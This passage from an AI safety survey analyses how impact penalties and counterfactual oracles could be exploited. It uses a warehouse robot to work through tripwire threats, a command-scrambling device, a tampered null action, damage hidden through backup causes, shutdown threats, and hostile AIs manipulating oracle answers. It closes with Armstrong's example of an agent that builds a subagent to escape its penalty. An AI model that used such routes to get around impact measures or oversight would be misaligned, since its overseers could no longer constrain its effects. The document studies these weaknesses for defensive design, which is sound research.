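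Armstrong and Levinstein's sealed box does not solve this, because it hides whether the AI is on and cannot hide a delivered parcel. They have a better answer for an AI whose only job is to send a message, O. They install a second system that sends a random message if the AI stays off, and compare only worlds in which the same message goes out:

R = max |P(V | X, O) − P(V | ¬X, O)|

If newspapers print the message, they print it in both worlds, so the coverage adds to the penalty only if they are reacting to the fact that an AI wrote it. But the penalty no longer restrains the message's own effects, and Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous.

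### Counterfactual oracles

The closest published discussion of outsiders exploiting a world that never happens is about oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. An oracle's forecast can make itself come true. If an oracle predicts that a company's share price will fall and everyone trusts it, they sell their shares and the price falls.

A counterfactual oracle is meant to avoid this. A random process occasionally erases an answer before anyone reads it, and the designers score the oracle only on erased answers, by comparing them with what then happens. The oracle cannot tell which answers will be erased, so it does best by always giving the answer that would be right if nobody read it. It has no impact penalty, but its incentives, like the warehouse robot's, depend on a world that usually doesn't happen.

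Wei Dai, a regular writer on AI safety forums, explained the idea in a 2019 post, *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, and listed problems it leaves unsolved. In one, which he called "Reward Takeover on Real Earth", the oracle might predict that a hostile party, such as an unfriendly government or another AI, will gain control of the data or rewards used to train it. It could then give answers that help that party and harm the user.

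The same concern came up in response to *Contest* (Stuart_Armstrong, 2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle. Dai suggested asking it to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum if nobody saw the prediction. Chris_Leong asked what would happen if another AI wrote some of those posts to manipulate the people reading the prediction. Dai replied that a private forum inside a research team would be harder to get into.

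Another commenter, cousin_it, proposed that people write a useful message to their past selves whenever the oracle's answer is erased, so that the oracle would predict the message. He warned that a hostile AI that arose in the world where the oracle was silent could write the message itself. If several oracles made forecasts over overlapping periods, he added, one could pass the message to the next, so that it reached people decades earlier. He concluded that nobody should use oracles that give long answers.

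Dai thought that was too sweeping and pointed out a condition. The hostile AI would have to give something up in its own world to influence a different world, in which nobody erased the answer. The attacker in the warehouse is in the same position. If the robot stays idle, moving six crates takes effort and gains the attacker nothing, because the benefit exists only in the world where the robot works.

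The outsider could be a large investor rather than a superintelligent AI. One of Armstrong's sample questions asked for Google's share price a month ahead. Suppose the investor plans to dump the company's shares if the answer is erased. The oracle correctly predicts a low price for that case. If the answer is not erased, its reader sells and the investor buys the shares cheaply. This attack is a deduction, and it works only if the investor can find out whether the answer was erased.

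*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) raises the underlying objection without assuming an attacker. If an oracle answers as though nobody will read its answer, that assumption becomes false once someone does. If the outcome depends on what the reader believes, the answer then describes a world other than the reader's.

Oracles also have a version of the replacement problem. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle that assumes it doesn't exist. People evidently want its question answered, so it predicts that they would build another oracle and ask that one, which would reason the same way. Armstrong's sample question deals with this by specifying that if the answer is erased, the programmers will not ask any oracle the question again for a month.

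*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) still uses this idea. It proposes asking an AI how likely an event is, assuming the AI's answer is deleted immediately. A second copy of the AI would check whether showing people the answer might cause harm. This check could catch some planted answers if the second copy recognizes the harm. The paper also warns that if the assumption contradicts what the AI has learned, any probability might seem valid. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this problem by giving their start signal a tiny but real chance of failing.

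*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) is more pessimistic. Using a true random number generator to decide when an oracle's answer is ignored can stop a deceptive AI from influencing that decision, but other AI systems would still exist in the world where the answer is ignored. They may be making predictions about the oracle and expecting people to read its answers. The paper suggests asking only about worlds that contain no powerful AI. The equivalent for the warehouse robot would be a baseline that leaves out the attacker, but the designer would first have to know who the attacker is.

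## How can an agent that is compared with doing nothing at each step be exploited?

The stepwise inaction baseline caused neither the interference nor the offsetting that Krakovna and colleagues found with the other baselines, and it was part of two of the three best combinations in their main tests. Because it is reset to the current state at every step, a staged starting arrangement soon stops affecting it. But an attacker can still threaten to respond to the robot's next move, or change what happens when the robot does nothing. Nobody appears to have tested either attack. Researchers have published most of the mechanisms involved, usually without an attacker in mind, and the attacks on the warehouse robot below are deduced from them.

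### Two forecasts for one delivery

An agent with rollouts makes two forecasts before it acts. In comments on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna describes the first as the action followed by k null actions and the second as k + 1 null actions, for every positive k. The forecasts cover the same period and differ only in the first action.

Suppose an attacker will break 12 objects if the robot delivers its parcel, and will do nothing if it stays idle. In the first forecast, the robot delivers the parcel and then stands still while the attacker breaks the objects. In the second, it stands still throughout and nothing breaks. The forecasts differ by 13 objects (the parcel and the 12 broken ones), so after the reward of 10, delivery scores 10 − 1 − 12 = −3. Idling scores 0, so the robot stays idle.

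This is a tripwire threat, which the agent sets off by moving. It requires less of the attacker than the attack with the caged crates, where the attacker had to move the crates or expose a bluff once the robot stood idle. Here the attacker has to act only if the robot works, so the only trace of a successful threat is an idle robot. A deviation measure that counts only losses doesn't help either, because nobody can restore the objects once they are broken.

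As with the caged crates, the threat works only if the robot thinks the attacker is more than 75% likely to follow through. A bigger threat can work at a lower probability, and with 100 objects at stake, anything above 9% is enough.

An attacker can also use the threat to make the robot do work. Suppose the attacker will break the 12 objects unless the robot moves some crates to another aisle while making its delivery. Each crate moved lowers the robot's score by 1 for the change and 0.5 for the effort, so moving n crates leaves it with a score of 9 − 1.5n, and it will move up to five. Under the inaction baseline it would move 17, because moving them brought the warehouse closer to the baseline.

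*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a human example with the same structure. Alice can press a button that destroys Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. Bob might refuse on principle, to discourage future blackmailers. The robot's penalty does not reward it for refusing, and treats the attacker's response like any other side effect, such as a vase falling off a shelf.

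### Penalties for other people's reactions

Krakovna and Turner discussed the harmless version of this problem in 2018. Turner worried that an agent penalized for every change would try to stop people from doing anything new in response to its actions. Krakovna answered that the stepwise baseline removes this incentive once the agent has acted, because people's reactions are then part of the next baseline. Before the agent acts, though, the rollout includes those reactions, so the agent favours actions that lead people to change less. She suggested calling this "ex ante clinginess", to distinguish it from clinginess after the agent has acted.

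Krakovna thought the property was desirable overall, because it also discourages an agent from causing harm through a chain of other people's actions. Turner agreed that a reasonable person would take others' reactions into account, but he worried that an agent might restrain people in advance, as hard as it could.

The warehouse robot shows how both could be right. Suppose a colleague will unpack the parcel and put its 12 items on various shelves. The robot counts those as 12 changes, so an ordinary delivery nets 10 − 12 − 1 = −3. If the robot can first shut the colleague in an office, it loses 1 point for the changed door and 0.5 for the extra effort, and nets 10 − 1 − 1.5 = 7.5. The same calculation would lead it to lock out an attacker who had threatened to break 12 objects, because the penalty doesn't distinguish the attacker from the colleague.

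Turner proposed intent verification as a remedy in *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018), the post that introduced AUP. In its simplest form, it adds a prohibitive penalty to any action that does not improve the agent's ability to achieve its own goal, compared with doing nothing. Turner hoped it would stop tricks such as clinginess and concealment, which both reduce the impact of people's reactions to the agent's plans. He acknowledged that the rule might be too strict.

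It would probably stop the robot from locking the colleague in, since a locked office doesn't help deliver a parcel. For the same reason, it would stop the robot from locking the attacker out, and the tripwire threat would remain. A designer could instead leave other people's reactions out of the forecast, but that invites scapegoating.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The length of the forecast determines which threats count. Krakovna and colleagues give each state a rollout value, which for a quantity V is

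RV(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γᵏ V(sₖ)

Here sₖ is the state after k null actions, the sum runs over every k from 0 upward, and γ is a discount factor below 1. A change that begins k steps later and lasts forever has a total weight of γᵏ. For the 12 objects, delivery therefore has a net score of 9 − 12γᵏ. If γ is 0.99, the threat stops the robot only if the objects would break within 28 steps. An attacker who needed more time could threaten more objects. With 24 objects, the limit would be 97 steps.

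The method of Turner and colleagues compares the two forecasts at a single future moment, so an attacker can exploit it in a different way. Someone who knew that moment could plan to remove 12 objects just before it and return them just after. The robot would lose the full 12 points for a disturbance that lasted one step. Under the formula above, it would lose at most 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 points for the same disturbance.

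Dropping rollouts removes any threat that the attacker carries out a step or more after the robot acts, so the robot nets its usual 9. But it also hides delayed damage that the agent itself causes, such as the vase falling off the conveyor belt.

A shorter rollout is a compromise between the two, but an attacker can get around it by acting sooner. No rollout length distinguishes threats from real damage, because the forecast includes which objects break and when, but not whether someone breaks them to influence the robot.

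An attacker could also exploit the rollouts' assumption that the agent stops for good after one action. *Towards a New Impact Measure* describes a test world in which an agent had to reach a goal without running over a dog. The AUP agent waited until near the end of its plan to enter the dog's path, because until then a forecast in which it entered and stopped carried a penalty. The test had no attacker, but one could delay a robot in the same way by keeping something fragile moving across its route.

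The assumption also makes threats easier to arrange, because the attacker can threaten damage that the robot could easily prevent. Suppose a shelf holding 12 objects will slowly tip over after the robot leaves, but the robot could return in time to steady it. The forecast leaves out the return trip, so the robot expects to lose 12 points for leaving. Lindner and colleagues propose forecasts in which the agent continues its normal behaviour instead of doing nothing. Such a forecast could include the return trip, but it wouldn't help with damage the robot can't prevent.

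### The scrambler

An attacker can also make a trivial action look enormous by changing what the agent's later null actions do. Stuart Armstrong described the mechanism in 2018 in a critique of AUP. He imagined a device, the scrambler, between the agent and the outside world. When it is on, it replaces each action the agent chooses with another according to

j ≡ i + f(h) mod l

The l possible actions are numbered from 0 to l − 1, and the null action is 0. When the agent chooses action i, action j reaches the world. The function f maps the history so far, h, to a shift that looks random but that the agent can calculate.

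Switching on the scrambler changes nothing outside it. An agent that knows the scrambler's mapping f can still do whatever it wants by choosing the action that the scrambler will turn into the desired one. Armstrong compared this to translating the agent's actions into another language. Yet the penalty for switching it on is typically huge, because the forecast from that point assumes the agent takes null actions, which the scrambler turns into other actions. In the comparison forecast the null actions are left unchanged, so the two forecasts soon differ greatly.

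Suppose the warehouse robot has four commands, in the order wait, drive, turn and grip, and a doorway on its route activates a scrambler that always shifts commands by one. "Wait" then makes the robot drive, and "grip" makes it wait. If the robot carries its parcel through the doorway, then in the rollout it keeps sending "wait", drives into a rack and breaks 12 objects. Delivery therefore has a net score of −3, so the robot stays where it is, even though it could deliver the parcel, send "grip" to stand still, and break nothing.

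Turner replied that the penalty should be high, because the scrambler interferes with the agent's ability to follow its programmed "do nothing" plan. If the scrambler swapped only the other actions, the penalty would be almost zero. Armstrong accepted the point but thought it showed that AUP was measuring something slightly different from impact. He didn't expect this to lead to bad behaviour, "except maybe under blackmail", where someone offers to keep the scrambler off if the agent provides something in return.

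Armstrong's aside is one of the few published suggestions that an outsider might exploit an impact penalty, but he did not develop it. In the warehouse, the attacker would threaten to activate the scrambler if the robot makes its delivery and offer to leave it off if the robot also moves some crates. Unlike threatening to break things, this never requires the attacker to damage anything, even if the robot ignores the threat, because the predicted damage comes from null actions that the robot only imagines taking.

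### When doing nothing causes damage

Even without a scrambler, the null action can be harmful, as it is for the car on the winding road. Lindner and colleagues consider this a particular problem for the stepwise baseline, which compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step. The inaction baseline has the same problem if an AI takes over a car that is already moving.

They conclude that a baseline should represent a safe way of behaving, whereas *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* requires only that it represent what happens by default. That is reasonable when nobody has chosen the default, but if an attacker can choose it, the agent may lose reward for preventing damage the attacker has arranged.

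Suppose the robot is carrying a tray of 12 glasses along with its parcel, and its arm normally holds on when no command arrives. An attacker edits the arm's controller so that it lets go instead, which means that doing nothing now smashes the glasses. If the robot delivers everything safely, all 12 intact glasses differ from the baseline, and it scores 10 − 1 − 12 = −3. If it does nothing, it scores 0, so the penalty leads it to drop the tray.

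Counting only losses would fix that calculation. Intact glasses are not a loss, so the robot would net 9 for a careful delivery. But it would also net 9 if it broke the glasses on the way, because they are broken in the baseline too. It would therefore take a bumpy shortcut if doing so saved any effort.

The robot can also lose points repeatedly for the same damage. Suppose that only breakages count and that the robot carries a single glass on a trip of 12 actions. With a one-step comparison, each action leaves intact a glass that would otherwise have fallen, so the robot loses 12 points and nets 10 − 12 = −2, which means one glass is enough to stop it. Rollouts weaken this attack considerably. For each of the first 11 actions, the glass breaks in both forecasts, only one step apart, so the robot loses 0.01 points if γ is 0.99. It loses a full point only for the last action, which puts the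 glass down safely. The total loss is 1.11 points, and the robot nets 8.89.

Rollouts expose the robot to delayed threats but partly protect it from a tampered null action. They protect it less when each action postpones the damage for longer. In Krakovna's example of the car on the winding road, the agent incurs a new penalty each time it turns the wheel to avoid a crash, even with rollouts. She called this a general problem that "needs to be fixed".

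An attacker may be able to change the baseline without access to the controller. The agents in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* learned what the null action does by trying it, and assumed that nothing would change in situations where they hadn't tried it. In the test worlds, this worked about as well as a perfect model. But if a robot learned this way, an attacker could knock something over whenever it paused. The robot would come to expect breakages from standing still, so its baseline would include them.

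One remedy is to replace the null action with something safer. Lindner and colleagues suggest a policy that experts know to be safe, such as keeping a car in its lane, but warn that writing one takes time and is not always possible. They say designers must solve this problem before using impact penalties for tasks that need continuous control. In a comment on Vika's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens and comparing the agent with that. Either change would make the edited arm controller less useful to the attacker, as long as the attacker couldn't also tamper with the replacement policy. Neither would stop a tripwire threat, because the attacker could promise to leave things alone when the robot follows the replacement policy.

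### Surroundings in which every action matters

The robot can face a large penalty in the sensitive surroundings that Lindner and colleagues describe, even when nobody threatens it and its null action is safe. They distinguish typical actions, such as moving about, from atypical ones, such as firing a weapon. Sensitivity to typical actions prevents the agent from working normally, while sensitivity to atypical ones may do little harm because the agent rarely needs them.

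An attacker could stop the robot by installing a machine that shuffles 12 trays every minute, in an order that depends on tiny vibrations in the floor. The machine runs whether or not the robot moves, and the trays are equally useful in any order. But if the robot drives past, the vibrations change and all 12 trays end up in different places than if it had stayed still. A robot that can predict this nets 10 − 1 − 12 = −3 for its delivery. To steer the robot instead, the attacker could put the machine beside the route they want it to avoid.

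A less capable robot would be harder to stop. If it couldn't predict the effect of the vibrations, every order would seem equally likely in both forecasts, so it would have no reason to expect a difference. Lindner and colleagues argue that, in general, the incentive to do nothing grows as an agent gets better at predicting detailed consequences. They don't recommend making agents worse at prediction, because agents also need that ability to avoid real damage.

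Coarser descriptions could help. If the robot recorded only how many trays were on the rack, the comparison would no longer include the shuffling. But Lindner and colleagues object that chaos can affect broad features, such as the weather, as well as fine ones, and that an advanced AI might change how it describes the world in order to predict it better.

Lindner and colleagues consider it more promising to compare probabilities, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. The agent would average over all the disturbances that don't come from its own actions, then compare how likely each outcome is if it acts and if it does nothing. In the warehouse, footsteps and passing lorries would also shake the floor, so every order of the trays would be about equally likely whether or not the robot moved, and the penalty would almost vanish. They knew of no method that had implemented this. It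 should work against the shuffling machine because the machine's output is effectively random. It wouldn't stop an attacker who reliably breaks 12 objects whenever the robot moves, because moving then makes the breakage more likely.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on AUP, adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is running and guarantees limits on how often violations occur. But if the deviation measure counts 12 shuffled trays the same as 12 broken ones, adjusting the weight cannot make the penalty for breaking them any larger than the penalty for shuffling them.

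### Threats to switch the agent off

AUP deliberately penalizes an agent for resisting shutdown. *Towards a New Impact Measure* illustrates this with an agent in a row of three squares that believes a human is 95% likely to switch it off. It has three goals, each worth 1 if it is in a particular square. If it is off, it can achieve none of them. If it disables the switch, it can achieve any of them, so the penalty is

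0.95 × (1 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 0.95

AUP then divides this by the impact of a small reference action (0.5 in the example) to get 1.9. The agent's main goal is worth at most 1, so disabling the switch is never worthwhile, and the agent lets the human switch it off.

The intention is to preserve human control, but the penalty does not depend on who is about to use the switch. Turner states that the result covers "any environmental dynamics which may disable the agent", not only designated off-switches. If a security robot expected a thief to succeed in switching it off, locking the door to keep itself running would incur the same penalty as disabling its owner's switch. The robot would therefore not resist the thief.

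Even without a reputation, the thief could stop the agent with a visible gesture at the right moment. In another version of the example, the agent initially sees a 0.1% chance that the human will switch it off, so disabling the switch has a scaled penalty of only 0.002. Then it sees the human getting the switch ready. The expected shutdown becomes part of the new baseline, the penalty jumps to about 1.9, and the agent does nothing.

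An outsider can also stop the robot from doing ordinary work by making shutdown depend on it. Suppose an attacker will probably cut the robot's power if it stays idle but leave it on if it works. Working then preserves goals that would be out of reach in the baseline. If q is the probability that the attacker follows through, the scaled penalty in Turner's example would be q / 0.5, which exceeds 1 when q is above 50%. The robot would then stay idle, even though the attacker would probably switch it off.

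The opposite threat has the same effect. If the attacker will cut the power only when the robot works, working makes the robot's goals unreachable, and the penalty is again q / 0.5. This version is better for the attacker because they never have to cut the power if the threat succeeds. Counting only losses would remove the penalty in the first case but not the second, and it would also stop penalizing the agent for disabling its off-switch.

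A threat to switch the robot off whatever it does usually adds nothing to the penalty for ordinary work, because the robot is forecast to end up off whether it acts or does nothing. In Turner's 2018 version, however, a failsafe makes the robot stop acting if it becomes certain that it will be off by the end of its planning period regardless of its actions.

Turner also hoped to use the threat of shutdown to encourage good behaviour. If people commit to switching the agent off only after it misbehaves, it has a strong reason to avoid anything they might disapprove of. An outsider who could cut the power might likewise commit to doing so only after the agent did something the outsider disliked, which would give the agent a reason to avoid those actions too.

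Other designs for keeping agents under control may be open to similar threats. Nayebi's design requires an agent to leave the predicted chance of a successful shutdown unchanged, and ranks this above the agent's ordinary task. Suppose an attacker threatens to damage the off-switch if the robot delivers a parcel. If the robot's prediction includes that response, making the delivery lowers the predicted chance of a successful shutdown. No reward for the delivery could make up for this, so threatening one switch would have the same effect as threatening ten or more objects.

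A designer could try to limit whose shutdown attempts the agent respects. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to shutdown can vary, and restates the aim as building an agent that does not try to prevent shutdown requests "in circumstances C". If C covered only requests from the owner, the security robot could lock its door against a thief. AUP has no such condition, because its penalty depends on which goals the agent can still achieve, not on who is trying to shut it down. With one, the robot would have to recognize its owner reliably, and a mistake could lead it to resist the person entitled to switch it off.

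## Can harm that is arranged to happen anyway hide the agent's part in it?

Besides using threats to make useful work look high-impact, an attacker can make damage look impact-free by arranging for it to happen whether or not the agent causes it. The winding-road example from Krakovna and colleagues, in which the agent spills coffee without penalty, is an accidental version of this. Nobody appears to have tested a deliberate version, and the attacks on the warehouse robot below are deductions.

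### Six doomed crates

Suppose six crates stand on the robot's shortest route to the loading bay. It can drive through and smash them, or lose 2 points by taking a detour. An attacker then sets a press to crush the same six crates before the job ends, and the robot cannot stop the press.

| Situation | Shortcut | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| No press, any baseline | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Press, starting-state baseline | 10 − 1 − 6 = 3 | 10 − 1 − 6 − 2 = 1 |
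| Press, inaction baseline | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |
| Press due in three steps, stepwise baseline with rollouts | 10 − 1 − 1.63 = 7.37 | 10 − 1 − 2 = 7 |

Without the press, the robot goes round. With it, the robot drives through the crates under every baseline.

The robot loses 6 points for broken crates on either route under the starting-state baseline, and none under the inaction baseline, because the press would crush the crates even if the robot did nothing. Under either baseline, the robot adds nothing to its penalty at the end of the job by smashing the crates itself, and it saves 2 points by skipping the detour.

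As in the earlier attacks, the robot only has to expect the press to run. If it uses the expected number of mismatched objects, it takes the shortcut under either of these baselines once it thinks the press is more than two-thirds likely to run.

Penalizing the robot at every step, as Krakovna and colleagues do, helps a little. Suppose the job lasts 20 steps and the robot loses 1/20 of a point per step for each changed object. Smashing six crates three steps early then loses it an extra 6 × 3/20 = 0.9 points, which is still less than it would lose by taking the detour.

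The stepwise baseline produces a similar discount through its rollouts. Damage that lasts for the whole forecast has a weight of 1, and damage that starts k steps later has a weight of γᵏ, so smashing the crates now costs the robot only the difference:

6 × (1 − γᵏ)

With γ at 0.9 and the press due in three steps, the penalty is 6 × 0.271 = 1.63 points instead of 6. If the press is due in four steps, the penalty rises to 2.06 points and the robot prefers the detour. With γ at 0.99, the attack still works when the press is up to 40 steps away. However, the robot must be surer than before that the press will run. In the three-step case, it takes the shortcut only if it thinks this is more than 91% likely.

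Without rollouts, the robot would receive the full 6-point penalty, because one step later the crates would still be standing in the comparison world. So the same rollouts that detect the harm to a vase on a conveyor belt also hide most of the damage here. If the robot compares the two forecasts at a single future moment, an attacker who knows that moment can schedule the press just before it, and the penalty falls to zero.

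### Harm with a backup cause

Philosophers call this preemption, when one cause brings about an outcome before a backup cause can. In the related case of overdetermination, two causes act at once and either alone would have been enough. The obvious test for causation, asking whether the outcome would have happened anyway, fails in both cases.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) takes an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the heart attack left him no worse off, yet it clearly harmed him. The paper also describes a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. Most people would say the drone harmed the refugees. An impact penalty that compared only the final death tolls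 with and without the bombing would be zero.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, begin with a formula that closely resembles an impact penalty:

h = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max(0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y))

The agent took action a in circumstances x, and the outcome was y. The symbol ā is a default action, and y* is an outcome that the default might have produced. U measures how well off the affected person is. The formula adds up how much better off that person would have been under the default, weighted by probability, and counts cases where they would have been worse off as zero. Someone has to choose the default for each question, and it might be no treatment when testing whether a medicine is harmful, or the standard treatment when judging whether a doctor was negligent.

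Because the formula uses what would have happened in each particular case, it can measure harm that doesn't show up in the overall odds. Richens and colleagues compare two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while the other cures 80% and kills 20%. Survival is 80% with both, but the second treatment kills some patients who would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1, compared with zero for the first.

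An attacker could use the same pattern to hide damage that isn't certain to happen. Suppose a careless forklift driver has a 20% chance of crushing a crate, and the robot's route blocks the forklift but gives the robot an independent 20% chance of crushing the crate. Armstrong and Levinstein's early penalty compares probabilities with and without the AI, so it would be zero here. The formula above gives an expected harm of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 crates. Armstrong and Levinstein mention in a footnote that someone interested in what the AI causes might prefer a counterfactual comparison to their conditional probabilities.

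The formula still fails when the backup is certain. Richens and colleagues show this with an example in which Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't. If the default is that Alice leaves Bob alone, he loses the clubs anyway, so the formula measures zero harm.

Their remedy is to count only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, but it also stops Eve from robbing him. If the calculation leaves out that second path, Eve steals nothing under the default, just as she actually stole nothing. Bob then keeps his clubs, and the harm is 1. Richens and colleagues call this the direct harm, and the version that counts every path the total harm. In the warehouse, the total harm of driving through the crates is zero. The direct harm is 6, because the press actually crushed nothing, and the calculation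 assumes the same under the default.

### Which paths should count?

Beckers and colleagues object that choosing the paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get the desired answer. Richens and colleagues reply that people do ask different questions. In one of their examples, Alice steals one dollar from Bob before Eve can steal two. In another, Alice shoots Bob because Eve is about to torture him to death. The causal structure is the same in both cases, but most people would say that Alice harmed Bob only in the first. Direct harm matches that judgment for the theft, and total harm matches it for the shooting.

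A robot would face the same choice. If it smashes one crate to stop a fire from burning all six, the direct harm is 1 and the total harm is zero. Always using direct harm would discourage that sacrifice, but switching entirely to total harm would let an attacker hide damage by arranging for a press to cause it anyway.

An attacker could also target a rule for choosing between them. Richens and colleagues suggest leaving out paths that run through other agents' actions when judging how harmful an action is in itself. Under that rule, an attacker would do better to use a press on a timer than an accomplice, because a designer might not count a machine as another agent.

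In *Do No Harm*, Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024) trained agents with a measure of this kind. They penalized a simulated rover and tractor-trailer only for breaking safety limits by more than a default safe policy would have. The resulting agents were safer than agents trained with existing methods. The penalty shrinks as a violation becomes unavoidable. Vaskov and colleagues intended this, because penalizing agents for unavoidable violations made training unstable. They mention that "bad actors" might push an agent into such a position, but they were concerned with whether the agent could still learn.

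An attacker could exploit that reduction. If six crates will break even when the robot brakes as hard as it can, the robot has little reason to avoid breaking those six, though it would still get the full penalty for breaking a seventh. The formula also gives later violations less weight, so the robot would get only a fraction of the full penalty for making the damage happen earlier, much as it does with rollouts.

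### Causes instead of comparisons

Instead of choosing paths, Beckers and colleagues use an existing definition of causation that allows some facts to stay as they actually were while the action changes. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Likewise, the press crushed no crates. If we hold that fact fixed and have the robot take the detour, the crates survive, so the robot caused the damage.

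An action x then harms someone if it meets two conditions:

u(o) < d

x rather than x′ causes o rather than o′, where u(o) < u(o′)

Here o is the actual outcome, o′ is a better one, x′ is another available action, and u measures how good an outcome is for the person. The default d is a level of well-being, whereas Richens and colleagues use a default action. If the owner can expect six intact crates, the robot has harmed the owner. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers and colleagues extend the definition to measure the amount of harm, which is positive exactly when these conditions hold.

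They argue that a default action can hide harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medicine and the patient has a rare allergic reaction. If prescribing that medicine is also the default action, there is no harm under the formula, because the doctor did not depart from the default. Richens and colleagues answer that the default should be no treatment when judging whether the doctor harmed the patient.

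The default level also has weaknesses. Beckers and colleagues give no general recipe for setting it, and they expect it to vary with custom. A waiter who gets no tip is harmed in the United States, where waiters count on tips, but not in countries where nobody expects one. If an attacker labelled the six crates as waste, a robot that set the default from the label might conclude that the owner expected nothing from them. The first condition would then fail, so smashing the crates would no longer count as harm.

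Compensating the victim could have the same effect. Richens and colleagues describe Alice stealing money from Bob, after which a sympathetic colleague gives him the same amount. Bob ends up where he started, so if the default is what he had before the theft, the theft doesn't count as harm under the definition. An attacker could get a robot to break valuable crates by promising the owner replacements.

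The judgment of harm also depends on which actions the model includes. Beckers and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in eight seconds, while its driver, Bob, needs ten seconds to take over. The car steers into the safety fence and injures him slightly. They call a harm strict only if the alternative would have been no worse. If the car's only alternative was to do nothing, it harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him. Bob says that the car could have alerted him and that he would have avoided both collisions. If the model includes that option and Bob is right about his driving, the harm was strict. Similarly, if a robot's model left out the option of dragging the crates clear of the press, the robot could not count that as something it should have done.

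### When both causes strike at once

Suppose the press comes down at the same moment the robot drives through the crates. The breakage is then overdetermined, and direct harm also fails to capture the robot's part in it. The press does not depend on the robot, so there is no path through the press to leave out, and the crates break under any default.

The definition used by Beckers and colleagues instead counts the robot's action and the press as a cause only together, because either would have broken the crates without the other. A designer would have to penalize the robot for taking part in a cause, and then decide how much of the loss to attribute to it.

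| Measure | Press due three steps later | Press strikes at the same moment |
|---|---|---|
| Extra end-of-job penalty, starting-state or inaction baseline | 0 | 0 |
| Stepwise penalty with rollouts, γ = 0.9 | 1.63 | 0 |
| Total harm, Richens and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Direct harm, Richens and colleagues | 6 | 0 |
| Causation, Beckers and colleagues | The robot caused the loss | The robot and the press caused it together |

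The last row looks best for the designer, but the same definition can attribute a harm to an agent that could not have prevented it. Richens and colleagues give the example of an officer watching a soldier drown. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't, so the soldier will die either way. The officer stays put, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. The definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter didn't fire while we imagine the officer attempting the rescue. In that imagined case, the second sharpshooter has no reason to fire either, so the soldier lives and the officer's decision counts as harmful.

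An attacker could use this to steer the robot. Suppose some crates are about to fall off a belt. One accomplice will smash them if the robot tries to save them, and another will smash them if it doesn't. Standing back counts as harm for the same reason the officer's decision does, but attempting the rescue doesn't, because the crates would have fallen if the robot had stood back, whatever the accomplices did. A robot that minimized harm in this sense would leave its work to attempt a rescue that was bound to fail. Finding causes is also computationally hard, which limits the definition to models with few variables, although Beckers and colleagues expect most practical cases to be small enough.

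### Matching effects by time and object

In 2018, while working on clinginess, Alexander Turner considered a case in which the guaranteed harm comes from a natural event. If an asteroid is about to devastate the Earth, an agent might cause damage of its own on the grounds that it would have happened anyway. Under Turner's rule, the agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step and is penalized for every effect that appears only if it acts and that then actually occurs. An effect counts as one that would have happened anyway only if it would have happened at the same time, in the same way and to the same objects. Turner concluded that an agent that could predict everything perfectly could not escape the penalty by blending its damage in with the asteroid's.

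The rule works against the original version of the press. The robot smashes the crates now, but the press would crush them three steps later. The effects therefore don't match, and the robot gets the full 6-point penalty. The shortcut is worth 3 points again, so the robot takes the detour.

But the robot could wait. If it loses fewer points by waiting three steps than the 2 it would lose by taking the detour, it does best by driving through the crates just as the press is due. An attacker could make the robot's damage match the expected damage more closely by replacing the press with a second robot of the same model, programmed to drive through the crates at that step. An attacker can choose damage that the robot can copy exactly, unlike an asteroid's damage, which is hard to imitate.

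Exact matching also creates a new way to stop the robot. Suppose a conveyor carrying 12 crates pauses for one step whenever a robot crosses it, so that every crate arrives safely but one step late. If the robot has to cross the conveyor to make its delivery, the rule counts the 12 late arrivals as 12 new effects, and the delivery scores 10 − 1 − 12 = −3. Comparing only the final states would give no penalty for the late arrivals.

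Turner also described a looser version that treats similar effects on similar objects as interchangeable. That would let an attacker change which objects are harmed. Suppose the press is about to crush six empty crates, but the robot breaks six full ones on its route and jams the press. Six crates break at the same moment whether or not the robot acts, so the looser rule would not penalize it for breaking full crates instead of empty ones.

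### Work done by a second agent

Harm can also go unpenalized when another agent causes it. In 2020, Stuart Armstrong showed how an agent could exploit this by building a second agent, called a subagent. In the example in *Appendix*, a robot has to press a blue button at the end of a long corridor lined with teleporters. A teleporter would let the robot go anywhere, and the designers don't want it to have that much power, so they use AUP with one other goal, standing on a red button that the robot can reach only by teleporting. Moving toward or away from a teleporter changes how easily the robot can achieve this goal, so with a large enough penalty, it zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from the nearest teleporter.

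Then Armstrong gives the robot materials for a subagent. The robot builds one while staying two moves from a teleporter, so its own ability to reach the red button never changes. The subagent walks to a teleporter and uses it to reach the blue button, while the original robot takes the null action forever and incurs no penalty. Building the subagent is worthwhile whenever walking to the button would take at least three turns longer than building it.

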